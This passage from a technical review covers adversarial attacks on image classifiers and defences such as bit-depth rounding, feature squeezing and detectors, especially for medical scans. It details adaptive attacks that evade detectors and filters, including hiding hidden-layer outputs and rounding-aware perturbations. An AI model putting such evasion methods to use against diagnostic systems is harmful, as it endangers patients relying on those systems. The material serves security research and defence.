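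Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public ImageNet models hosted by Hugging Face, whose settings they could check afterwards, with ten models in each experiment. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average and a JPEG quality setting took 70. Resizing took 632 queries if any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible, but only 49 if the attacker tried common sizes. They did not test bit depth, but the method should work well for it, since there are few depths to try and the attacker can change pixel values within their supposed levels. The attacker needs to identify the settings only once per service, and even 632 queries is few compared with the 5,000 used on each picture.

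### Saving the attack as an image file

Any picture an attacker uploads is already quantised once, because ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% of them produced pixel values that these files cannot store. They remark that checking for whole numbers would be the simplest defence against most published attacks.

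If an attack changes one pixel from 120 to 120.3 and another from 131 to 130.6, saving the file restores both originals. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the damage with the attacks' own code, mostly on ImageNet. These are some of their results:

| Attack | Success before saving | Success after saving |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
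| NES (queries, uses probabilities) | 100% | 53% |
| Boundary Attack (queries, labels only) | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. The basic iterative method lost nothing because it moves pixels by whole levels. Attacks that seek the smallest change suffer most because they stop just past the boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also points out that rounding can bring such a picture back across it. Even large changes can fail for this reason. In two examples from Bonnet and colleagues, the changes to pictures for an adversarially trained network averaged about 7 and 10 levels, yet saving the pictures restored the right labels.

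The remedy is to choose for each pixel whether to round up or down. Bonnet and colleagues minimise

(u + q)² + λ · g · q

where u is the attack's change to the pixel, q the rounding error and g the gradient of a loss that falls as the picture becomes more adversarial. With λ at 0, the formula keeps the change as small as possible and erases anything below one level. A larger λ favours whichever direction helps the attack. They search for the smallest λ that still fools the network, which takes at most 18 extra runs. On ordinary networks, the saved pictures then worked almost as well as the unsaved ones. One turned a street sign into a "doormat" with a root-mean-square change of 0.32 levels, equivalent to moving about one value in ten by a single level.

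This method requires white-box access. A query-only attacker can search among images with whole-number pixel values from the start, as Bu and colleagues did with close to 100% success, although their method needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its label. Attackers who see only labels can treat saving the image as rounding to 8 bits and use the aware attack described above. The 8-bit format therefore defeats attacks that ignore the rounding but adds very little difficulty for attackers who account for it.

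### Examples made on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a substitute model and sends it to the target, hoping that both make the same mistake. Static tests of rounding, such as Xu and colleagues', are in effect transfer attacks under conditions that favour the attacker, because the substitute is the target's own network without the rounding. An attacker without access to the target has good reason to use the larger margins that got Sharma and Chen's examples past feature squeezing. The thermometer-encoded network is a clearer case of transfer, because the most damaging examples in its designers' own tests came from a separate model.

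Ordinary preprocessing weakens transfer attacks too. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many earlier tests fed adversarial examples straight into the target network, and that the attacks did worse once the target's usual resizing and cropping were restored. The comparison doesn't show how much rounding would add. Rounding should hinder transfer attacks less than it hinders decision-based attacks, because a transfer attack doesn't need to learn anything from small differences between answers.

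### Slowing and detecting query attacks

A defender can also add random noise to the probabilities a network returns, as Aithal and Li (2021) did in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*. On ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success rate of Sign-OPT, a targeted attack that uses only labels, from 100% to 0%. JPEG compression of the input was much less effective against attacks that use probabilities, lowering the success rate of one from 100% to 66.5% and of another to 89%.

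Rounding the probabilities to 8, 4 or 2 bits did not reduce the success of the two attacks tested. This result is surprising and needs an independent check, because the measured probabilities on CIFAR-10 differed by only about 0.0002 between neighbouring queries, and rounding to four levels should usually erase such a difference. The noise results also come from attacks with default settings. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, default settings made rounding look far stronger than it was. Adding noise to the classifier's answers would not protect against a transfer attack.

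Rounding may weaken newer query attacks less than older ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses three label-only attacks, including RayS, which replaces the continuous search for the nearest boundary with a discrete search. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches among the inputs of an image-generating network, which have far fewer dimensions than the picture. *GreedyPixel* (2025) tries all eight ways of moving a pixel's three colour values up or down by the full budget. With no limit on the size of the change, it fooled an ImageNet model every time, using 1,620 queries on average. Rounding is less likely to erase full-budget moves and changes to whole features than to erase faint random noise, but only a test on rounded inputs could confirm this.

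An operator might do better to monitor the queries. Blocking accounts that trigger the feature squeezing detector, as Xu and colleagues suggested, is crude, because a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 250 false alarms for an honest user who sends 5,000 pictures. Comparing the pictures with each other is more informative, because a decision-based attack sends thousands of near-copies of one image. However, an attacker can spread these over many accounts, and an attacker who uses a substitute model sends only the finished picture.

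## Rounding and smoothing applied to medical scans

Most tests so far used photographs and handwritten digits, which remain recognisable after losing some detail. A truck, for example, is still easy to recognise when each colour channel is reduced to 16 shades. But a diagnosis from a medical scan may depend on a faint difference in grey or a speck a few pixels wide, and a squeezer that removes an attacker's changes may remove these too.

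### From the scanner to the classifier

CT, MRI and X-ray machines usually store 12 to 16 bits per pixel in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Twelve bits give 4,096 possible values. In CT, each value corresponds to a measure of X-ray absorption in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1,000 and water at 0. MRI has no such scale, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines.

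A screen cannot usefully show 4,096 greys, so software selects a range of values, called a window, and spreads the available greys across it. For a value H, a lower edge L and a width W, the brightness between 0 and 1 is

y = min( max( (H − L) / W, 0 ), 1 )

A common soft-tissue window for CT scans runs from −160 to 240 Hounsfield units. Values below that range become black and those above it white. Many classifiers receive the result as an 8-bit image, so the ordinary pipeline already includes a form of input quantisation.

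Converting a CT scan to an 8-bit image through a display window stops some attacks on the stored file. Changing the values for air in the lungs, at around −850 HU, has no effect in a soft-tissue window. But inside the window, one HU equals 0.64 of an 8-bit grey level, so a change of two HU or more always survives rounding. An attacker who alters the 8-bit image itself avoids the conversion.

The amount a squeezer then removes depends on the window. The table below lists typical window widths, and its last column converts the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget into HU.

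| Window | Width | One step, 8 bits | One step, 5 bits | One step, 4 bits | Budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 80 HU | 0.3 HU | 2.6 HU | 5.3 HU | 2.5 HU |
| Soft tissue | 400 HU | 1.6 HU | 12.9 HU | 26.7 HU | 12.5 HU |
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 5.9 HU | 48.4 HU | 100 HU | 47.1 HU |

Retinal and skin photographs come from colour cameras, usually at 8 bits per channel, so the results for ordinary colour photographs are a better guide to them than to CT scans.

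### Faint lesions and coarse greys

Xu and colleagues used 4-bit and 5-bit rounding for colour photographs. A grey CT picture may not tolerate this any better, even though rounding removes fewer of its possible values, because organs in the abdomen differ from each other, and from many of their lesions, by only tens of HU or less.

If a patient's liver measures 60 HU and a lesion in it measures 50, 4-bit rounding in the soft-tissue window gives both the value 53.3, and the lesion disappears. If the liver measured 45 and the lesion 35, they would fall on either side of a rounding threshold and become 53.3 and 26.7, so the contrast would grow from 10 HU to 26.7. Averaged over all positions of the two values relative to the thresholds, a 10-HU contrast vanishes about 62% of the time at 4 bits and 22% of the time at 5 bits.

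The brain window has finer steps, but its contrasts are also smaller. Grey and white matter differ by roughly 10 HU, and an early stroke may darken the brain by only a few HU, less than one step at 4 bits. Rounding does the least harm in the lung window, where a solid nodule differs from the surrounding air by several hundred HU.

The noise in real scans reduces these losses because it keeps the pixels of a uniform organ from all rounding to the same level. With random noise of 12 HU (standard deviation), about 29% of the liver pixels in the first example round up to the next level, compared with 8% of the lesion pixels. Averaged over many pixels, the two regions still differ by 9.7 HU after rounding. A network that averages over an area could therefore find a large lesion after 4-bit rounding, though a lesion of a few pixels would be much harder to find. Smoothing the picture before rounding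 would remove the noise and much of this benefit.

The noise helps an attacker in the same way. A change of 12.5 HU, the usual attack budget in this window, is larger than the lesion's contrast. Rounding affects both alike, so rounding coarse enough to erase the attack reliably would also erase the lesion.

Chen and colleagues' separation condition, under which a codebook of pixel values protects a classifier, leads to the same conclusion. To withstand a change of 12.5 HU, the true values would have to be more than 40 HU apart. At that spacing, the condition holds only if noise moves each pixel by no more than about 5 HU. Fat, at around −100 HU, is far enough from the abdominal organs to meet the condition, but liver, spleen and muscle are too close together.

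### Small findings and median filters

Microcalcifications are specks of calcium, often less than half a millimetre across, that can be an early sign of breast cancer. In a mammogram with pixels 0.1 mm wide, the smallest specks cover one pixel or a few. The table shows how many bright pixels remain when a median filter passes over a square speck on a darker, uniform background. The 2×2 filter is Xu and colleagues' version, which takes the larger of the two middle values.

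| Width of speck | Bright pixels before | After 2×2 median | After 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 mm | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 mm | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The 2×2 filter removes single bright pixels and slightly enlarges bigger bright specks. It removes dark details more readily. A fracture that appears as a dark line one pixel wide disappears, because every 2×2 square that contains part of the line also contains two brighter pixels.

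Resizing makes the problem worse. Many research classifiers take 224×224-pixel images. At that size, a chest X-ray that covers 35 by 43 cm has pixels 1.6 to 1.9 mm wide, so a 3 mm nodule is about two pixels across and a 3×3 filter covers about 5 mm of the patient. A mammogram reduced to the same size would lose most microcalcifications before any squeezing, so a classifier meant to detect them needs full-resolution images or patches.

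Median smoothing works best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and evidence is mixed on how well these attacks work on scans. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried a single-pixel attack on 200 chest X-rays and failed on every one. They suggest that a grey pixel gives an attacker less to change than a colour pixel. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that one-pixel attacks can produce adversarial examples in nearly all types of medical dataset, including greyscale X-rays. The two results are compatible if the attack works on a small share of images. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* supports this reading by citing a lung-scan study in which a one-pixel attack lowered accuracy by 2–3%, while FGSM, a one-step gradient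 attack, lowered it by 36%. The attacks that median smoothing counters best therefore seem to be among the weaker ones on scans.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also used blur as an attack. For each X-ray, they searched for the smallest amount of Gaussian blur that changed the label, which reduced accuracy from 70–73% to 3–6%. They describe this group of attacks as almost unsuccessful, which doesn't match these figures. Many of the images were visibly blurred, so the filter was often stronger than a typical squeezer. The result still matters for feature squeezing, because a clean X-ray can trigger a false alarm if blurring changes its label.

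### How easily diagnostic models fail

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one detected melanoma in close-up skin photographs. All three were versions of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on medical images. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 0.02 (about 5 levels, if pixel values ran from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0% on all three.

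Attacks also worked without access to the model. Finlayson and colleagues built adversarial examples on a separately trained network of the same design, then used them on the target model. Its accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs. They also made adversarial patches, visible stickers that work on any picture, which lowered accuracy to below 10% even when transferred. As a control, they pasted in pieces of real images that the model strongly associated with the wrong diagnosis, and accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. Rounding and light smoothing are unlikely to remove a large, high-contrast patch.

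Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the experiment with much smaller budgets and the same network design. More recently, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five network designs on 660 skin photographs. These are the results under projected gradient descent for networks with ordinary training:

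| Source | Images and network | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Retina, ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 91.0% | 0.00% |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 0.00% |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Skin, ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 87.6% | 0.00% |
| Ma and colleagues | Retina, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Ma and colleagues | Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 93.99% | 0.00% |
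| Ma and colleagues | Skin, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 87.62% | 0.43% |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 88.94% | 0.91% |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin, ConvNeXt | 4/255 | 87.73% | 15.15% |

Neethunath and colleagues tested five ordinary networks under a stronger attack. The best kept 12.73% accuracy, and the other four kept 0.30% or less. The skin photographs were JPEG files, but they were compressed before the attack, so the compression could not remove the changes the attack made.

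Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and if their budget of 1/255 is on that scale, it is only half a grey level. At 0.3/255, their chest X-ray classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 0.56%. An 8-bit file cannot store changes this small, although a 12-bit or 16-bit scan could store some of them. A defender should check how many of these attacks remain after the image is saved before crediting a squeezer with stopping them.

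The chest X-ray result also needs careful interpretation because the undefended classifier was weak despite its 94% accuracy. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was only 61.25%, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier can have high accuracy and a low AUC if most of the X-rays are healthy and it labels nearly all X-rays healthy. The equivalent classifier in Finlayson and colleagues' tests had an AUC of 93.7%, so their result is better evidence that a useful X-ray model can fail.

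There is less evidence for other kinds of scan. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* summarises a mammogram study in which FGSM lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The attacked images scored below 0.2 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so the changes were large. A review in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) lists a study of X-rays and MRI with losses of up to 100%.

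### Why smaller changes might be enough

Ma and colleagues argue that medical image classifiers can be fooled by smaller changes than classifiers of natural photographs, and offer two explanations. The first is that tissue texture may make the network respond to regions that have little to do with the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more places to make effective changes. They mapped how strongly each part of an image influences the classifier's loss, and found that the sensitive area was larger in some medical images than in photographs. They call texture only a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

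Ma and colleagues' main explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, whereas these medical tasks have two. When they altered images step by step in two adversarial directions, the loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around photographs.

Neethunath and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation well. The small MobileNetV2 had 0.00% accuracy under the strongest attack, the same as the much larger ResNet-50. The only ordinary network that kept more than 1% was ConvNeXt, which is not small. Size may still contribute, but a smaller network is not a defence by itself.

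The comparison with photographs is also uneven. Ma and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that targeted attacks on photographs often need perturbations larger than 8/255. A two-class medical attack only has to cross one boundary, whereas a targeted ImageNet attack has to reach one label out of 1,000. Untargeted attacks on photographs need much smaller perturbations, about 2/255 in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. There is strong evidence that medical classifiers are vulnerable, but weaker evidence that they are more vulnerable than other classifiers.

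Finlayson and colleagues give different reasons for concern, specific to medicine. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an attacker can alter those with little risk that a human reviewer will notice. Many published models adapt the same few ImageNet networks, which makes transfer attacks easier, and hospitals are slow to replace software. Scans are also highly standardised, so an attack does not have to survive changes in lighting or angle. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this standardisation could also help defenders, by making preprocessing designed for a particular kind of medical image work well.

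### Tests of filters on medical images

Few published studies test that idea, and feature squeezing seems to have been tested little or not at all as a detector on scans. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) has the most detailed test of a related filter. The study used CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, and a classifier that predicts six labels, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

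Rao and colleagues tested a filter called pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with others from a small square around them. It then applies non-local means, the patch-averaging filter that Xu and colleagues used as a squeezer. Rao and colleagues ran five gradient attacks with ten iterations and a budget of 4/255. They describe some of these tests as white-box, but the attacker built the examples on the network without the filter, so the attack was static.

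| Defence | AUC, clean | AUC, attacked | Attack built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | – | – |
| Pixel deflection and non-local means | 0.703 | 0.681–0.694 | Network without the filter |
| Adversarial training | 0.876 | 0.804–0.858 | The defended network itself |

The filter lowered the AUC on clean X-rays by 0.175, nearly half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Attacking the filtered classifier with projected gradient descent lowered the AUC by only another 0.015. Adversarial training gave a higher AUC on both clean and attacked X-rays, even though its attacker had full access to the defended network.

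Rao and colleagues give exact figures for the undefended network only at a budget of 0.3, where its AUC fell to 0.027, so it isn't clear how much the filter recovered at 4/255. They did not retrain the classifier on filtered images, which had helped Guo and colleagues a great deal on ImageNet, and they left out a part of the original method that steers the changes away from important regions. A better-tuned version would probably lose less. But most of the six labels describe large findings, and the set included no nodules, which a filter is more likely to erase.

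As the attack budget grew, the filter's AUC stayed almost level while that of adversarial training fell. Putting the filter in front of the adversarially trained network therefore helped only above a budget of about 0.03. This pattern is weak evidence about larger budgets in general, because a static attacker does not try to get changes through the filter.

The closest match to input quantisation is the Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation, which replaces pixel values with intervals before the classifier is trained. According to Ashraf and colleagues' review, its designers tested it on chest X-rays and CT scans of COVID-19 patients against six attacks, including projected gradient descent, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and reported high accuracy and better protection than conventional discretisation. A rounding step has zero gradient, which can disable standard attacks like these six, so the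 result could reflect gradient masking.

Ashraf and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to clean children's chest X-rays after FGSM and projected gradient descent attacks on pneumonia classifiers. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%. Much of the damage therefore remained, even when the attack targeted only the classifier.

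Their review also describes MedRDF, which classifies several noisy copies of a scan, takes a majority vote and uses the results to estimate how reliable the answer is. Like feature squeezing, it checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered, but it adds noise instead of removing detail. Its designers tested it on COVID-19 and skin images.

Some defences remove detail inside the network instead. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* (2024) reduces the number of features that the network computes from chest X-rays and combines this with adversarial training. It reports that performance stayed above 90% of its original level, but that result cannot be credited to the reduction alone. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues replaced max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling, a kind of smoothing.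 Accuracy was still 0% under all five gradient attacks.

There is even less evidence for JPEG compression as a defence for scans. The benchmark in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) does not provide any, because it compares diagnostic models protected by adversarial training. The medical image tokenisers that Loughzali and colleagues attacked are a better-tested form of quantisation, but they offered little reliable protection.

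### Measuring what the filter costs patients

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm a squeezer does, because disease is usually rare. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans correctly, 50 of which show disease. If 4-bit rounding makes it miss the disease in 25 of those 50, accuracy falls only from 100% to 97.5%, but sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the classifier catches, falls from 100% to 50%.

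A detector that compares each scan with a squeezed copy does not lose those 25 cases if a radiologist reads every rejected scan. However, its overall false-positive rate can hide the same imbalance. If it rejects the 25 scans with faint disease and 25 healthy ones, the overall rate is 5%, but it has rejected half of the diseased patients' scans and fewer than 3% of the healthy ones. Tests on scans should therefore report the rates for diseased and healthy patients separately, and break down the diseased group by the size and contrast of the finding.

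Such a test should include attacks that change only the lesion. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary attacks disturb wide areas outside it, which helps to explain why their detectors reached AUCs above 98% against attackers who did not try to evade them. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), designed for skin and retinal photographs, uses one network to outline the lesion and another to generate changes inside the outline, with a penalty for altering the local texture. To remove these changes, a filter has to alter the part of the picture that the doctor most needs to see.

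## Adaptive attacks on defended medical models

Researchers have mostly tested filters for medical scans against attackers who ignored the filters. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested adaptive attacks on five other medical defences, all from established conferences on computer vision or medical imaging. They rebuilt each defence, checked that it worked against the attack in its original paper, and then designed a new attack for it. They report that none of the original papers covered attackers who adapt to the defence.

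### Five defences and the attacks built for them

MGM (multivariate Gaussian model) is a detector. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer on clean scans, and raises an alarm when a new scan's outputs are unlikely under that distribution. The attacker has to change the diagnosis while keeping the outputs likely, so the obvious method is to add the log-likelihood to the attack's loss. Apart from a constant, it is

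log-likelihood(z) = −½ · (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the vector of outputs, μ its mean over clean scans and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the outputs vary. This made the attack numerically unstable, so Levy and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a squared distance, ‖z − μ‖₂², and minimised that.

They don't explain the instability, but a likely cause is that some outputs hardly vary on clean scans. Suppose two outputs are each 0.1 away from their means, and their standard deviations are 0.01 and 1. The likelihood's gradient divides each deviation by that output's variance, so the first output's term is 10,000 times the second's and dominates the gradient. The squared distance weights both outputs equally. Its minimum is also at μ, where the likelihood is highest, so a scan that gets close enough to μ passes the real detector too.

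GMM, a later defence, fits a separate distribution for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The attack on MGM failed against GMM, so Levy and colleagues used a two-stage attack. They first lowered the network's confidence in the correct diagnosis until it classified the scan as the nearest wrong one. They then raised both the network's confidence in that wrong diagnosis and the detector's confidence that the scan was a normal example of it.

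The ensemble defence averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks, in this case for sorting lung nodules on CT into benign and malignant. The attack computes a one-step change for each network and averages the changes:

x′ = x + ε · (1/N) · Σᵢ sign( ∇ₓ Lᵢ(x, y) )

Here N is the number of networks and Lᵢ is the loss of network i. If brightening a pixel would increase the loss of four out of five networks and darkening it would increase the loss of the fifth, the average sign is 0.6 and the pixel brightens by 0.6ε. A pixel changes by the full ε when the sign is the same for all the networks. Taking the sign of each gradient before averaging prevents a network with large gradients from dominating the average.

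The denoiser, a network built into the classifier and trained with it, learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. Its designers had claimed protection only against attackers who lack the classifier's parameters, so Levy and colleagues did not use the parameters in their attack. They trained several substitute networks with the same denoising design, attacked them with the averaging method above and used the most effective adversarial examples on the real classifier.

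The last defence adds layers of radial basis functions, whose output depends on the distance between the input and a learned centre. These layers made the search for adversarial images harder, so Levy and colleagues took many small steps, ran several attack algorithms on each image and kept the best result.

### Performance before and after

All the attacks stayed within the L∞ budgets of the original papers. The last two rows are for segmentation, in which the network outlines a tumour or skin lesion. They show the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted outline matches the true one and 0 when the two don't overlap.

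| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Radial basis functions | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Retinal OCT | 99.0 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
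| Radial basis functions | Brain MRI, outlines | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| Radial basis functions | Skin, outlines | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

Adapting the attack lowered classification accuracy by another 50 points on average. The average drop for the two segmentation rows is 41 points, although the paper's text gives 30.

The MGM row probably measures the detector more than the diagnosis. Levy and colleagues set MGM to reject 5% of clean scans, which alone would give a figure close to 95.2. The detector's AUC is easier to interpret. It fell from 96.9% under the original attack to 0%, which means that the detector rated every attacked scan as more normal than every clean one. This happened because the attack had pulled the outputs closer to the mean than those of real scans. A defender could also reject scans whose outputs are unusually close to the mean, but the attacker could then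 stop a little further from it.

The results for radial basis functions are harder to trust. Under the original attack, the defence lowered accuracy on chest X-rays from 62.3% to 50%. On skin images, the defended network scored higher under attack than on clean pictures. Levy and colleagues could not get the original code, so they rebuilt the defence on a different network. They also changed the ensemble's networks and used public CT scans instead of a private set. The ensemble result is still damaging to that defence, since a single gradient step reduced an adversarially trained system's accuracy to 0%.

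Both GMM and the radial basis functions kept some performance, which Levy and colleagues attribute to gradients that are harder to compute. If so, a better attack might lower their performance further. Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to secure and sign their image files instead of relying on such defences.

### From denoisers to rounding

None of the five defences rounds pixel values or compares a scan with a squeezed copy, so these results provide little direct evidence about input quantisation. The denoiser is the most similar to it, because it also removes fine detail to try to remove the attack. Rounding should be easier for an attacker to imitate, because anyone who knows the bit depth can copy it exactly, whereas the substitute networks had to learn their own denoisers, which would have differed from the real one. On ordinary photographs, He and colleagues had already defeated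 rounding with small changes.

The denoiser's collapse is less surprising than MGM's, however, because the denoiser was already weak, adding only 13 points under the original attack. Rounding can also protect images whose pixel values fall into a few well-separated groups, although most scans aren't like this.

No one seems to have published an attack designed to defeat bit-depth reduction or feature squeezing on scans. The closest work, by Loughzali and colleagues, is on medical image tokenisers, and several defences in it stopped working once the attack passed gradients through the quantiser. Other tests on medical images appear to use static attacks, and even their results are discouraging.

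*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports an experiment with images of bone fractures. After feature squeezing, only 14% of adversarial images got the label that the classifier had given the original image. For DeepFool, the figure was 4%. On average, the squeezed DeepFool images differed from the originals about 14 times as much as the unsqueezed ones did, so squeezing may have damaged the evidence for the diagnosis. The experiment classified the squeezed images but didn't compare predictions before and after squeezing, so it doesn't test the detector that Xu and colleagues recommended.

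*Medusa* (2025) tested four input-processing defences on a system that retrieves medical images and text to help a language model answer questions. The defences were bit-depth reduction, random resizing, a neural compressor called ComDefend, and DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with an image-generating model. All four reduced the attack's success only moderately, and the attack does not seem to have been adapted to any of them.

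*When Background Matters* (2026) tested an attack on medical vision-language models defended with ComDefend and Gaussian noise. The attack scored higher than an earlier one, for example about 0.51 against 0.42 on the open model Qwen-VL. This comparison shows which attack works better against these defences, but not how much protection they give.

### Medical Aegis and the claim to resist adaptive attacks

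The main claim that a defence can handle adaptive attacks on medical images comes from Medical Aegis, proposed in 2021. Its first layer, Cushion, removes the finest (high-frequency) detail from a scan to limit what an attacker can manipulate. The second, Shield, is a set of networks, one for each diagnosis, that predict the logits the protected classifier should produce. A large gap between the predicted and actual logits is a sign of an attack. The paper acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks easily get past earlier defences, and describes Medical Aegis as the first to deal with such attacks on medical images.

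Medical Aegis has much in common with feature squeezing, since its Cushion layer is close to a squeezer and its Shield layer is a consistency check. An independent test would include both layers in the attack's loss and look for changes in coarse patterns that survive the filter. Levy and colleagues did not include Medical Aegis among the five defences they tested, and no other group seems to have published a retest.

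Some of its designers also developed a stronger attack on medical detectors, which they presented at a conference in 2021 and later extended. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, first explained why ordinary attacks on scans are so easy to detect. Take a network with two diagnoses, 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants diagnosis 1. For output zᵢ of the last hidden layer, the gradient of the attacker's loss is

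∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of diagnosis 1, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights that connect zᵢ to the two diagnoses. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes, so the sign is the same at every step. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.7, the gradient is −0.495 when p₁ is 0.01 and −0.005 when p₁ is 0.99, and in both cases the attack tries to raise zᵢ. The attack also keeps moving pixels by full-sized steps, because it uses only the sign of the pixel gradients. The hidden outputs therefore drift far from those of any real scan.

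To prevent this, Yao and colleagues added a term for every layer of the network. They modelled the layer's outputs on real scans of the target diagnosis as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and penalised the distance to the most likely cluster:

J_hide = Σₗ (λₗ/2) · (fₗ − μₗ)ᵀ Σₗ⁻¹ (fₗ − μₗ)

Here fₗ is the output of layer l, μₗ and Σₗ are the centre and covariance of the chosen cluster, and λₗ is a weight. Unlike Levy and colleagues, they kept the covariance, but they first averaged each channel's outputs, which leaves far fewer numbers to model.

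The table gives the AUC of five detectors against projected gradient descent with this extra term, at an L∞ budget of 1/256. Without the term, every AUC was at least 99.4%. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality compare a scan's hidden outputs with those of its neighbours, while Mahalanobis distance measures how far those outputs lie from the mean. The last two detectors are trained to separate clean outputs from attacked ones.

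| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 73.4% | 82.3% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 73.2% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| Support vector machine | 23.1% | 5.8% | 75.5% |
| Neural network | 58.6% | 33.7% | – |

The attack changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of chest X-rays and all brain scans. It used the classifier's parameters, without knowing which detector was in place. Knowing the detector would help an attacker evade it. With the basic iterative method on chest X-rays, the hiding term lowered the kernel density detector's AUC to 70.8%, and an older attack designed for that detector lowered it to 58.2%.

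Detectors for photographs withstood attacks better. On CIFAR-10, with a budget eight times as large, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell only from 91.4% to 82.7%. Yao and colleagues had found that attacks can shift a medical network's hidden outputs much more than a photograph network's, which makes careless attacks on scans easy to detect but also lets a careful attacker hide them easily.

The attack can also work without the classifier's parameters, though less reliably. When the attacker built examples on a substitute network with a perturbation budget of 4/256, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on chest X-rays fell to 8.6% for one network design but only to 85.9% for another. Saving the scan in an 8-bit file might interfere with the attack, which moves pixels by a fiftieth of 1/256 at a time, because most of its changes would be rounded up or down. An attacker would have to choose the rounding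 carefully, as Bonnet and colleagues did for photographs.

Yao and colleagues tested six published detectors, but not Medical Aegis. Its designers' claim may be right, but so far only their own evaluation supports it.

### A noise detector from 2026

Researchers are still proposing detectors that check whether a prediction is stable. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add random noise to a scan and measure how much the classifier's output changes. This is feature squeezing with noise in place of the squeezer. They repeat the test eight times and flag the scan if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation seen on clean scans.

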